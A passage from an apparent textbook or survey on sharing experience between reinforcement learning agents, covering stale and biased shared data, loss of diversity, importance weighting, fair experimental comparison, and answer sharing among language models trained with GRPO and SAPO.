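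Stepping back works only where agents can undo their last move without changing anything else. A rover can leave an area and see the reward fall, but a predator cannot return a captured prey to the grid. The test can also miss contributors. If an area needs two rovers and three are present, the first to step back makes no difference to the reward and gets no credit, even if it found the area.

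## Recognising and preventing harm from sharing

Shared records can harm a receiver in four main ways. They may describe partners that have since changed, or contain too many lucky outcomes. They can also make all the agents alike, or come from policies so different from the receiver's that training becomes unstable. These problems look much the same on a learning curve, because in each case the return flattens or falls. Practitioners can tell them apart by tracking the data, the value estimates and the policies.

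### Outdated records

When the second warehouse robot also started using the middle aisle, trips there slowed and the first robot's records of quick trips went out of date. Suppose a quick trip is worth 8, a slow one is worth 2, and half of the first robot's records predate the change. Its estimate of a trip's value settles near 5, which is too high now that trips are slow. Grouping the TD errors by the age of the record reveals the problem, since the errors average +3 for old records and −3 for new ones. Without the change, both averages would be near zero.

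A shared transition depends on the sender's partners, and one of them may have been the receiver at an earlier stage of learning.

Researchers used to deal with outdated records by keeping only a short buffer or by turning replay off. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two ways to keep the old data. One is to store the probability of the partners' actions with each record and multiply the training loss by

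(probability of those actions under the partners' current policies) / (probability when recorded)

This extra ratio would have corrected the estimates in the Left/Right game. If the second robot's use of the middle aisle has risen from 10% to 80%, old records with the robot in the aisle get a weight of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, and the rest get 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22. Among 100 old records, the 10 slow trips have a total weight of 80 and the 90 quick trips a total of 20, which matches the robot's current 80% use of the aisle.

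Such weights can become very large, so Foerster and colleagues clipped them to between 0.01 and 2. In the warehouse, the 10 slow trips would then have a total weight of 20, the same as the quick ones, as if the second robot used the aisle half the time. The ratios of several partners also multiply, so if each of four partners is now twice as likely to take the action it took, the weight is 16. Foerster and colleagues raised the weights to the power 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of agents. Without clipping, this reduces 16 to 2, but it also makes the correction inexact.

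Their other remedy is a fingerprint, a few numbers added to each observation to indicate when the record was made. They used the training episode number and the exploration rate ε, which is the probability that an agent acts at random. The network can then learn one value for the middle aisle in episode 200 and another in episode 2,000. The fingerprint only has to distinguish between the partners' policies that occur in the buffer, so it doesn't have to describe them in full.

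Foerster and colleagues tested both remedies in StarCraft battles between equal teams of three or five marines. Each agent controlled one marine and saw only part of the map. Training lasted 2,500 episodes, and ε fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500.

Agents without replay did worst in every case, so even uncorrected old data was better than none. With feed-forward networks, which have no memory of earlier steps, importance weights improved slightly on plain replay, and fingerprints improved on it far more. Combining the two did not help further. The weights did little because most of them fell to about ε or less once ε was low, so most of the buffer hardly affected training.

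Recurrent networks gained less from these remedies. Neither remedy helped them in the smaller battle, though fingerprints did in the larger one. The randomness of the marines' movements already gave these networks a rough indication of when in training an episode took place. A linear model could estimate the exploration rate ε from a network's internal state, even when the network had trained without fingerprints.

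A fingerprint adds only two numbers to a record, and the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends storing one. For shared experience, the fingerprint has to describe the sender's partners at the time of recording. The episode number is enough if all the agents train on the same schedule, but an agent that joins late needs its own label. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes another option, in which all agents sample the same stretch of the same episode so that they train on records from the same moment.

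### How old is too old

Most of the direct evidence on the age of replay data comes from single agents. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) varied the buffer's size and the age of its oldest data separately, using Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on 14 Atari games. A transition's age is the number of training updates since the agent recorded it. The table shows the median change in performance for a buffer of one million transitions.

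| Age of the oldest data, in updates | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| 25,000 | +17% |
| 250,000 (standard) | 0 |
| 2,500,000 | −57% |
| 25,000,000 | −77% |

These figures overstate the effect of age. All the agents made the same number of updates, so replacing a buffer's contents ten times as fast required ten times as much play. Some of the gain from fresher data must therefore come from having more data. But in two games with very rare rewards, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents with a buffer of ten million transitions did worse when they kept only the newer data, apparently because they no longer found the reward.

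Islam, Teru and colleagues (2019) better isolated the effect of the transitions' age in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift*. They trained agents on simulated movement tasks using only transitions that were at least a set number of episodes old. Agents performed worse as this minimum age increased. Sampling from the whole buffer worked best in that comparison.

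Multi-agent studies disagree about how much history to keep. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that QMIX learned more stably with a buffer of 5,000 episodes than with 20,000. *SMIX(λ)* (2019) also found that performance fell beyond a certain buffer size, and suggested 1,500. But in *FM3Q* (2024), where two teams played against each other, larger buffers gave better results and small ones made learning unstable. This may be because a team must still be able to beat its opponents' old strategies, while a cooperating agent only needs to suit its partners' current ones.

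Since the best buffer size depends on the task, a safeguard that doesn't require choosing one is worth trying. *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (2017) adds the latest transition to every training batch, because both very small and very large buffers can hurt learning. DEER, introduced in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025), adjusts replay priorities to account for changes in the environment. It improved performance by 11.54% over the best existing replay methods on four changing movement tasks, though with a single agent. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) build a new buffer in every round for teams of language models. They pair the current agents' attempts with those of a comparator, such as an earlier version of the same agents.

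### Too many lucky outcomes

Even an up-to-date record can mislead if the sender chose it for its result. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so its true value is 1. Eight agents each try it 100 times and win 10 times. If their estimates are already correct, a win has a TD error of 9 and a loss −1. Seven of the agents each send the eighth agent the 10% of their transitions with the largest errors, which are all wins.

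The receiver now has records of 80 wins and 90 losses. The average reward in these records is 800 / 170, or about 4.7, nearly five times the true value. If another action reliably gives a reward of 3, the receiver will switch to the gamble and lose two thirds of its average reward. Every record it received was true, and every sender was in the same situation as the receiver, so checking the records for validity would not have found the problem.

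The clearest sign of harm from sharing is a difference in average reward between received records and the receiver's own records of the same action. In this example, the averages are 10 and 1. A growing gap between predicted and actual returns is a less specific sign, because Q-learning can overestimate values even without sharing.

Prioritized replay has a similar bias, which Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) corrected in the original paper on the method, *Prioritized Experience Replay*. An agent that draws its own 100 records with an exponent of 0.6 and makes no correction would settle on an estimate of about 2 for the gamble, because it trains on wins too often. The remedy is to multiply each update by

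wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

where N is the number of records in the buffer and P(i) is the probability of drawing record i. At β = 1 the correction is complete. Schaul and colleagues start with a lower value and raise it to 1 by the end of training. They expect a small bias to matter little while the policy is still changing quickly.

This correction restores the average of the records in the shared buffer, which is 4.7, but P(i) contains no information about the losses that the senders did not share. No weighting of the received records can restore those losses, because the senders had zero probability of choosing them.

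A sender can fix this by adding a random sample of the rest. If each sender shares its 10 wins and 5 of its 90 losses, and the receiver gives each of those losses a weight of 90 / 5 = 18, the average is 1 again. This requires 50% more communication and makes training noisier, since a few records stand for many. Reducing sharing towards the end of training, by analogy with Schaul and colleagues' schedule for β, would require less communication. The lucky records would then gradually leave the buffer.

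Changing the selection rule can also help, but only if the rule ignores how each attempt turned out. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, separate the uncertainty that more data could remove, E, from the randomness that no amount of data would remove, A. They set the priority of a transition to

½ log(1 + E / A)

If two actions both have an E of 1 but their rewards have variances of 0.1 and 9, their priorities are 1.20 and 0.05. The agent therefore spends less time on rewards that are mostly luck. In a test where five choices had the same average reward but different amounts of noise, replay by TD error concentrated on the noisiest choice and learned the averages less accurately. On 57 Atari games, the new priority gave a higher median score than TD error did with the same network. The network makes ten sets of predictions to measure uncertainty,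 so each iteration took 13% longer than DQN's on a GPU and 55% longer on a CPU.

However, agents that used this priority to choose what to share would still favour wins. E includes the squared gap between the outcome and the current estimate, which is 81 for a win and 1 for a loss. With a variance of 9, a win gets a priority of 1.15 and a loss gets 0.05. Souza and colleagues' requests for rarely visited situations avoid this bias because they specify the situation and action but not the result.

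The bias may be tolerable in many tasks. If the situation and the action fully determine the result, selecting successes changes how often the receiver trains on them but not what it learns from each one. SUPER's large gains in Pursuit suggest that this kind of selection can do much more good than harm. But luck includes the behaviour of partners, so a capture that succeeded because a teammate happened to be nearby will look like a good move to a receiver that doesn't know where the teammate was.

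### Loss of variety

Agents that train on the same records tend to make the same choices, so they explore the same places and produce even more similar records. *Experience Constrained Hierarchical Federated Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale UAV Teams* (2026) points out that prioritized replay makes this worse, because learners that sample independently still concentrate on the same high-error transitions.

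*Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct experiment. Ten DQN agents each played their own copy of a game in which players combine elements to make new ones, and exchanged random samples from their replay buffers. One task had two chains of recipes. Following either chain to its end gave a moderate reward, but the highest reward required going partway along both and combining the products.

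Groups in which every agent shared with every other never found the best result. Groups arranged in a ring, where each agent shared with its neighbours, found it in 20% of trials. Groups with a changing network, where agents shared in pairs and occasionally visited another pair, found it in 65%. All of these groups succeeded when there was only one chain to follow, so full sharing did no harm when agents had nothing to gain from exploring differently.

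In the two-chain task, groups that didn't share were not significantly different from any other group, so that task doesn't show that the changing network was better than no sharing. In a harder task with ten chains, the changing network beat every alternative, including no sharing. Loss of variety may not be the only reason full sharing failed, since an agent with nine partners also has much less of its own data in its buffer.

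Nisioti and colleagues also propose measures that can reveal the problem before performance falls. One is conformity, the percentage of agents that finish an evaluation with the same element. Another is the number of different experiences in each agent's buffer and in all the buffers combined. If ten agents each have 1,000 different experiences, the combined total is 10,000 when none overlap and 1,000 when all the buffers are the same. A combined total close to a single agent's total means that the group has little variety left, even if each buffer is varied.

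Comparing buffers cannot show whether agents behave differently, so it helps to compare their policies too. A designer can give all the agents the same observations and average the distance between their action probabilities. System neural diversity (SND) is a measure of this kind. One of the baselines in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps SND at a target value, but the experimenters had to search for the best target in each task, so more diversity is not always better.

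Recent work on language models suggests that variety is difficult to restore once lost. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents working together began to overlook the same security flaws in code, and one biased agent made others biased even after its removal. Using different random seeds or mixing different models did not noticeably help. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) tested five copies of one model on mathematics problems and found that deliberately exploring one another helped little once the agents were nearly interchangeable. This evidence is indirect because the agents in both studies influenced each other by interacting, not by training on shared data.

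The risk of losing variety is also why the followers in Shitanda and colleagues' method never train on one another's data. Losing variety can do even more harm to agents that need separate roles, as the Left/Right game showed. The first remedy to try is sharing less often and with fewer partners, as in the changing network. This gives each agent time to follow up its own discoveries before the others' records arrive.

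### Policies that drift too far apart

Too much variety causes a different problem. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained ten Q-learners that took turns playing episodes and all learned from one buffer. On most of 55 Atari games, the individual agents did worse than a single agent with the same total amount of data.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the same batches, with one agent producing 90% of the data and the other 10%. The agent that produced less scored significantly lower, and the gap was about as large as the one between the group's members and a single agent. Since both learned from the same data, the difference must come from how well the data matched each agent's own behaviour. An agent that rarely acts on its own estimates collects little data that could correct them.

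The harm can be hard to see if only the group's score is recorded. When the ten agents voted on each action, the group often did as well as a single agent or better, even though its members performed poorly on their own. Larger buffers didn't reliably help. Using fewer agents, or having them share some network layers, improved their individual performance but made their votes more alike, and voting then helped less.

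Lin and colleagues had more success with an auxiliary task, in which each agent also learns to predict the other agents' value estimates. This teaches each agent's network to represent situations that matter to the others, while its policy remains separate. In a simulated walking task, the gap between group members and a single agent shrank from roughly 3,000 points to about 500. The extra outputs added at most 5% to the Atari agents' network parameters.

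Lin and colleagues' agents used no importance ratios. In methods that use them, very different policies also produce extreme weights. Suppose a receiver goes left with probability 0.9 and a sender does so with probability 0.1. In 100 of the sender's records, the 10 left turns each get a ratio of 9 and the 90 right turns each get 0.11, so a tenth of the records have 90% of the weight and the effective sample size is about 12.

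The weights also make updates uneven. A batch of 32 such records contains about three left turns on average, but roughly one batch in 29 contains none. A batch with six left turns has 16 times the total weight of a batch with none. The imbalance is much worse over five steps. The sender goes left five times in a row only once in 100,000 attempts, but that sequence has a ratio of 9⁵, or about 59,000, and accounts for 59% of all the weight. Training may run for a long time without such a sequence, then change abruptly when one appears.

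Clipping prevents these jumps but reduces accuracy. The table again uses single steps, with assumed values of 5 for going left and 1 for going right, so the true value of the receiver's policy is 4.6.

| Treatment of the ratios | Left turns' share of the weight | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 90% | 4.6 | 12 |
| Cap at 2 | 67% | 3.7 | 22 |
| Cap at 1 | 50% | 3.0 | 36 |
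| Discard records with ratios above 5 | 0% | 1.0 | 90 |

The cap increases the effective sample size but moves the estimate towards the value of a policy that the receiver doesn't follow. Discarding the extreme records gives the largest effective sample size and by far the worst estimate, because it removes every example of the action the receiver prefers. A large effective sample size therefore doesn't prove that training is sound. The trust region that Schmitt and colleagues use avoids this mistake, because whether it keeps a record doesn't depend on which action the sender took.

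Data from the receiver's own older policies can cause the same trouble. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) trained a learner on data from policies picked at random from its recent past. With a delay of up to 30 updates, the data included many actions the learner had since learned to avoid. Ordinary policy gradients and PPO, which clips importance ratios, ended with errors about ten times as high as those of the paper's new method. That method calculates its weights from the learner's current policy instead of the old one. Even with delays of up to 100 updates, it did better than the others did with a delay of at most one update.

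For a team that already shares experience, the simplest first step is to combine more fresh data with a trust region. If the trust region removes most of a sender's records, the two agents can gain little from sharing experience directly.

### Diagnosing a failing run

The table adds a fifth cause, which is that shared data can displace the receiver's own. This may have contributed to Souza and colleagues' failed runs. Several causes can occur together, and a remedy for one can make another worse. A larger buffer, for example, leaves more room for the receiver's own data but also keeps outdated data for longer.

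| Symptom | Likely cause | Quantity to log | First change to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns fall after partners change their behaviour | Outdated records | Average TD error, with its sign, by age of record | Add the training episode and exploration rate to each observation |
| The agent prefers actions that pay less than it predicts | Too many lucky outcomes | Average reward of received and own records for the same action | Send a weighted random sample as well, or select without regard to results |
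| Agents stop finding new solutions or take the same role | Loss of variety | Distance between policies, and different records per agent and per group | Share with fewer partners and less often |
| Returns jump or collapse from one update to the next | Extreme importance ratios | Effective sample size and the largest record's share of the weight | Use more of the receiver's own fresh data and skip states where the policies differ widely |
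| Learning slows as the number of senders grows | Displacement of the receiver's own data | Own share of the buffer and of each batch | Lower the bandwidth or cap the total received |

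## Testing whether sharing caused the improvement

Suppose four warehouse robots start sharing experience and deliver 20% more boxes. They may have learned from each other's discoveries, but the gain could also come from the extra training data that sharing gave each robot, from better-tuned settings or from luck.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) describes a single-agent experiment that shows how misleading a large gain can be. In a grid world, an agent with memory beat one without by 25 percentage points. The memory also let the agent count the steps of the episode, and its network was about four times as large. A memory-free agent with an equally large network came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory when it received the time step as an input. The larger network alone brought no measurable benefit, so most of the advantage came from access to the time step.

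A fair test of sharing can follow these steps:

1. State the claim in advance, including the tasks, the measure and the point in training at which it applies.
2. Decide which resource is scarce and give every method the same amount of it.
3. Build sharing as a switch in one program, and check that the program reproduces independent learning when the switch is off. In SEAC, this means setting λ to 0.
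4. Tune all methods with the same effort, then train them again with new random seeds.
5. Add controls that each remove one feature of the sharing method.
6. Estimate the variation between runs from a pilot, and use it to set the number of runs.
7. Report every run, including the failures.

Choosing the tasks after running the experiments can change the result. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reanalysed published data from 14 StarCraft maps. Across all 14, QMIX beat VDN, a simpler method. On a subset of six maps, a typical number for a paper, the difference disappeared.

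Tuning matters just as much. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for safe single-agent learning. Lowering one setting, which limits how much the policy changes in an update, raised three methods' rewards on one task from about 30 to about 81, putting them ahead of a method that had outperformed them.

### Budgets that cannot all match

Experimenters can match five budgets: environment steps, gradient steps (updates to an agent's network), samples per gradient step, computation and communication. With four agents, matching some of these budgets makes others differ.

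In Christianos and colleagues' settings, each agent collects 20 transitions between gradient steps, five from each of four copies of the environment. An independent agent trains on only those 20, while a SEAC agent also trains on 60 from its partners, for a total of 80. The table compares the two over a million environment steps and shows two ways to give independent agents the same batch size as SEAC agents.

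| Method | Environment steps | Gradient steps | Samples per gradient step | Transitions received per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 million | 50,000 | 20 | 0 |
| SEAC | 1 million | 50,000 | 80 | 3 million |
| Independent, larger batch, same experience | 1 million | 12,500 | 80 | 0 |
| Independent, larger batch, same gradient steps | 4 million | 50,000 | 80 | 0 |

An on-policy agent that uses each of its own transitions once can match SEAC on any two of the first three budgets, but not all three. It also cannot match SEAC on communication, because independent agents send nothing.

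The Q-learning version that Christianos and colleagues tested matches the first three budgets because each agent draws a quarter of a fixed-size batch from each of the four buffers. Each agent therefore trains on its own transitions only a quarter as often as it would without sharing.

SEAC's comparison tests whether partners' data help when an agent adds them to its own, whereas the Q-learning comparison tests whether partners' data are more useful than the data they replace. Partners' data could easily help as an addition without being more useful than the data they would replace.

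Giving SEAC and independent agents equal computation would hardly have changed the comparison, since sharing added less than 4% to the processing time. With networks large enough for training to take up most of the computation, SEAC could need almost four times as much as independent agents, which could use the difference to practise for longer. Methods given the same number of environment steps can also differ greatly in running time. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tests, an off-policy method took 41 minutes for 500 million steps and an on-policy one took 13 minutes.

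Physical robots are usually limited by environment steps, and simulated ones often by computation. Gorsane and colleagues recommend 2 million environment steps for off-policy methods and 20 million for on-policy ones, which need more experience but often take little more time per run. In Pursuit, SEAC needed about ten times as many steps to catch up with SUPER, so this tenfold difference would have made the two roughly level.

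### What each control isolates

| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No sharing | Does sharing help at all? |
| Larger batch of own data | Would more data of any kind have helped as much? |
| Random sharing at equal bandwidth | Does it matter which transitions agents send? |
| Sharing everything | Does it help to send fewer? |
| Parameter sharing | Is it worth keeping separate policies? |

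The first control, a baseline of independent learners, is becoming less common, although no other baseline can replace it for testing a claim about sharing. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 29 papers on cooperative agents from 2022 and found that this baseline had largely disappeared.

Christianos and colleagues used parameter sharing, which trains a single policy on every robot's data, to check whether SEAC's agents simply benefited from processing more data. The single policy did worse than independent learners in the warehouse, so extra data alone was not enough. But a single policy also stops the robots from taking different roles, which could have cancelled out a benefit from the data. Training independent robots with larger batches would have been a better test, but the experiments didn't include it.

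SEAC's loss also sums the agents' terms instead of averaging them, so its gradients can be up to four times as large. The optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients and should remove most of this effect. Trying several learning rates for both methods would show whether any of the effect remains.

A control that shares random transitions has to match the number that agents actually send, which may differ from the target. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues set SUPER's quantile rule to a target bandwidth of 0.0001, agents sent nearly ten times that much, because 0.0001 of a 1,500-error window is less than one error.

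Sharing everything also displaces some of an agent's own data if the replay buffer stays the same size. Giving each of SUPER's eight pursuers a buffer of 960,000 slots instead of 120,000 would let it keep as much of its own data as it would without sharing. If full sharing still failed with the larger buffers, the loss of an agent's own data could not be the reason.

### What three runs can establish

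A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and so determines the network's initial weights and the agent's random choices. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with very different returns. With s₁ and s₂ as the standard deviations of two methods' results over three runs each, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between their averages is

difference ± t √( (s₁² + s₂²) / 3 )

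The multiplier t would be 1.96 if the true standard deviations were known. Estimates from three runs are so imprecise that t is between 2.9 and 4.2 in the examples below, which use SUPER's published results and assume three runs per method.

| Comparison | Difference in reward | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, quantile rule against no sharing | 273 | 261 to 285 |
| Pursuit, sharing everything against no sharing | −33 | −53 to −14 |
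| Battle, quantile rule against no sharing | 7.6 | 1 to 14 |
| Battle, sharing everything against no sharing | −0.2 | −16 to 16 |
| Battle, quantile rule against sharing everything | 7.8 | −6 to 22 |

Three runs are enough to establish the huge gain in Pursuit. In Battle, they suggest that the quantile rule beats no sharing, but they aren't enough to establish that it beats sharing everything. They also don't rule out an effect from sharing everything in Battle, since the interval includes a gain twice as large as the quantile rule's. Even with five runs and the same standard deviations, the interval in the last row would still barely include zero.

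These intervals assume that results follow a normal distribution. A rank test avoids that assumption by using only the order of the results. If the methods are equally good, five runs per method give 252 equally likely orders, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008 (*GoAnt*, 2026). With three runs there are 20 orders and the smallest p-value is 0.10, so even the result in Pursuit could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

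Three runs can also miss an occasional failure. Sharing by TD error had a 26% failure rate in Souza and colleagues' cart task. At that rate, there would be a 41% chance that none of three agents from separate runs failed, and a 5% chance that none of ten did.

Tomilin and colleagues saw a similar problem when they ran each method with 20 seeds. On average, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. But on two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

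### Choosing the number of runs

For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference Δ, each method needs about

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (σ / Δ)² ≈ 15.7 (σ / Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, works this out for a σ of 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points needs 16 runs per method, 3 points needs 44 and 2 points needs 99. SEAC's gain in the smaller warehouse would have needed about 13 runs per method by this formula, compared with the five that Christianos and colleagues used. In the larger warehouse, five were plenty.

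Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce the number of runs needed. If the two methods' results have similar variances and a correlation of ρ across seeds, r paired runs are as informative as r / (1 − ρ) unpaired ones, so a correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to doubling the number of runs. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in a simulated economy with 100 households. Under one objective, the estimated effect of a basic income on wealth inequality had an interval of −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it.

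Using the same seeds for runs with and without sharing may help less when agents share experience, because the first received transition changes the receiver's network and the two runs can diverge from then on. *GoAnt* treats its runs as unpaired for a similar reason. Reusing seeds takes no extra work, but experimenters should measure the correlation between the paired runs before relying on it.

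More evaluation episodes make each run's score more accurate, but they cannot replace more runs. The number of runs needed also depends on which score is used. Reveron-Fonseca found that about ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success, while a yes/no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task needed about a hundred. Chance during evaluation caused 76% of the variation in that verdict.

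Four robots in one warehouse count as one observation rather than four, because they affect one another's results and sharing makes them more alike. An experimenter should also compare whole teams, because if sharing and non-sharing robots worked in the same warehouse, the sharing ones could look better simply by taking the others' requests.

Gorsane and colleagues' protocol is a reasonable default. It uses ten training runs per method and 32 evaluation episodes every 10,000 steps, and reports 95% intervals. To combine results across tasks, it rescales the returns and takes the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results before averaging. It shows the uncertainty with bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the runs within each task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains why these intervals matter, citing an analysis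 of Atari results in which useless changes looked beneficial more than half the time when averages of five runs were compared without intervals.

Two parts of the protocol can hide harm from sharing. The interquartile mean would have discarded 25 of the 26 failures in the cart task, so the failure rate needs to be reported separately. The protocol also evaluates the best policy found during training, which hides any later collapse in performance. Christianos and colleagues' published evaluation returns also come from the best saved models. Reporting results for the last policy as well would reveal any decline.

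Testing many controls or tasks also raises the chance of a false positive. *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (2026) reports using Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. With five controls, the smallest p-value must be below 0.01. A rank test with five runs per method can produce a p-value that small only if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

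### Early speed, final level and the weakest agent

Sharing can speed up learning without improving the final policy, as with Tan's hunters. Tomilin and colleagues measure speed by the area under the learning curve:

efficiency = (1 / (R\* T)) ∫ R(t) dt

Here R(t) is the return after t steps, T is the length of training and R\* is the best final return of any method in the comparison. Suppose sharing robots earn nothing for the first 20% of training and 8 per episode afterwards, while independent robots earn nothing for the first 50% and 10 per episode afterwards. The sharing robots have an efficiency of 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the independent ones, which finish with the better policy. In Tomilin and colleagues' tests, ranking methods by efficiency also gave a different order from ranking them by final reward.

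The size of the measured gain can therefore depend on when it is measured. In Battle, the quantile rule led independent learning by 24.5 points halfway through training and by 7.6 at the end. To claim that sharing raises final performance, experimenters have to keep training until the independent agents stop improving. If they stop earlier, they can only claim that sharing was ahead at that point.

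The average return can also hide an agent that sharing has harmed. Suppose four robots deliver 10 boxes each without sharing, and 16, 15, 15 and 2 with it. The average rises by 20%, but one robot's deliveries fall by 80%. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises reporting more than the team's return, and Christianos and colleagues plot the best and worst robots separately. Separate plots are only possible when each agent has its own reward.

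The lowest score tends to understate a robot's true performance because it is partly due to bad luck. If four robots are equally good and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest will average about 1 below their true level. An experimenter can avoid this bias by identifying the weakest robot in one set of evaluation episodes and measuring its return in another.

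## Sharing attempts between language models during training

Language models can also learn by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. The model's observation is the problem plus the text it has written so far, each action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and a rollout is a complete answer.

Sharing experience is simpler between language models than between robots in one warehouse. Each model answers without a partner, and the checker gives the same text the same reward whichever model wrote it, so a correct answer is valid experience for every model. The remaining difficulty is learning from an answer that the receiving model would almost never have written.

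### Why a model learns nothing when every attempt fails

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It needs no critic. The model writes K answers to the same problem, and the checker gives each one a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's average:

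Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Many versions also divide this by the group's standard deviation. The model then minimises

GRPO loss = − (1/K) Σᵢ meanₜ min( wₜ Aᵢ, clip(wₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

where meanₜ averages over the tokens of an answer. The importance ratio wₜ is the current model's probability of token t divided by its probability under the slightly older version that wrote the answer. With ε = 0.2, the clip removes any incentive to push a ratio further once it has moved 0.2 away from 1 in the intended direction. Many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

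If one of four answers is right, the average reward is 0.25. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are wrong or all four are right, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0. The gradient is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A model that solves a problem with probability p fails on all K attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. At p = 0.05 and K = 4, this happens 81% of the time. GRPO therefore provides the least training signal on the problems that are hardest for a model, and another model's correct answer could supply that signal.

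### SAPO: exchanging answers as text

The company Gensyn developed SAPO (Swarm sAmpling Policy Optimization) for networks of small models that train on one another's answers. Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, tested it with eight copies of Qwen2.5, an open model, in its version with 0.5 billion parameters. The copies trained for 2,000 rounds on nine kinds of puzzle, including arithmetic, propositional logic and calendar problems. Each round had four steps:

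1. Each model makes eight attempts at each of its own problems.
2. It publishes every problem with the correct answer and its eight attempts, all as plain text.
3. From the groups that the other models publish, it discards those in which every attempt has an advantage of zero, then draws some of the rest at random.
4. It converts the received text into its own tokens, checks the answers itself, and trains on them with GRPO as if it had written them.

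The last step does not account for how likely the sender was to write an answer. The importance ratio compares the receiver only with its own recent version, so even an answer the receiver would almost never write starts with a ratio of 1.

Every model trained on eight groups per round, and the experiment varied how many of those groups came from other models. The total in the table is the sum of all eight models' rewards over all of training, so it reflects both how fast they learned and how well they performed at the end. The last two columns follow from the set-up.

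| Own / received groups | Total reward | Answers written per round by all models | Groups on offer to each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 0 | 562 | 512 | None |
| 6 / 2 | 854 | 384 | 42 |
| 4 / 4 | 1,093 | 256 | 28 |
| 2 / 6 | 946 | 128 | 14 |

Taking half the groups from other models nearly doubled the total reward, although the models together wrote only half as many answers.

Training became less steady as the models relied more on each other. When six of a model's eight groups came from other models, average rewards repeatedly rose and fell, while they varied much less without sharing. Amico and colleagues give two explanations. Good models may get worse by training on weaker models' answers, and the shared pool may deteriorate when every model takes a lot from it and contributes little. The last column of the table supports the second explanation. In the 2/6 runs, each model needed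 six groups from a pool of 14, minus any that were uninformative. If eight were uninformative, all six that remained would go into its training batch. The models would then train on nearly the same answers, much like the fully connected groups in which Nisioti and colleagues saw variety disappear.

The comparison with no sharing favors the sharing runs, because only they could discard uninformative groups. A model training alone kept all eight of its groups, including those in which every attempt had failed. If half of all groups are uninformative, the lone model learns from four groups per round, while a model in the 4/4 runs learns from two of its own and four received ones. A better control would let the lone model write extra answers and discard uninformative groups too. Sharing might still require less compute, since several models can use each published group.

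The filter could also have raised the totals directly, if they include the rewards of received answers. Discarding groups in which every answer failed raises a weak model's average reward before it has learned anything. But this effect would be largest in the 2/6 runs, which scored lower than the 4/4 runs, so it can't explain the whole pattern.

Some of the early gain may have come from learning the correct answer format, which raises a model's reward without improving its reasoning. The checker gives no reward for an answer it can't parse. Amico and colleagues at first added a separate reward for correct formatting, but dropped it because the correct format spread through the group almost immediately.

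The published ranges show variation among the eight models, not between repeated runs. Gensyn also has an interest in the result because it built SAPO for RL Swarm, a network it runs.

Thousands of volunteers tried the method on that network, using their own hardware and a variety of models. After each round, a judge program sent each model a random question and scored its single answer. After about 175 rounds, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters did significantly better in the network than alone. The stronger Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, did about as well either way.

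Models in the open network sampled at random from all the answers they received, so the gain for Qwen2.5 suggests that sharing can help even without the filter, at least for a weak model. Amico and colleagues suspect that better selection would help stronger models too, because groups without a useful reward signal were overrepresented in the shared pool.

### Three levels of sharing

SAPO shares whole answers, but models can also share less. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) compares three levels of sharing, all built on GRPO. The models train at the same time on the same problems, but each keeps its own weights and vocabulary.

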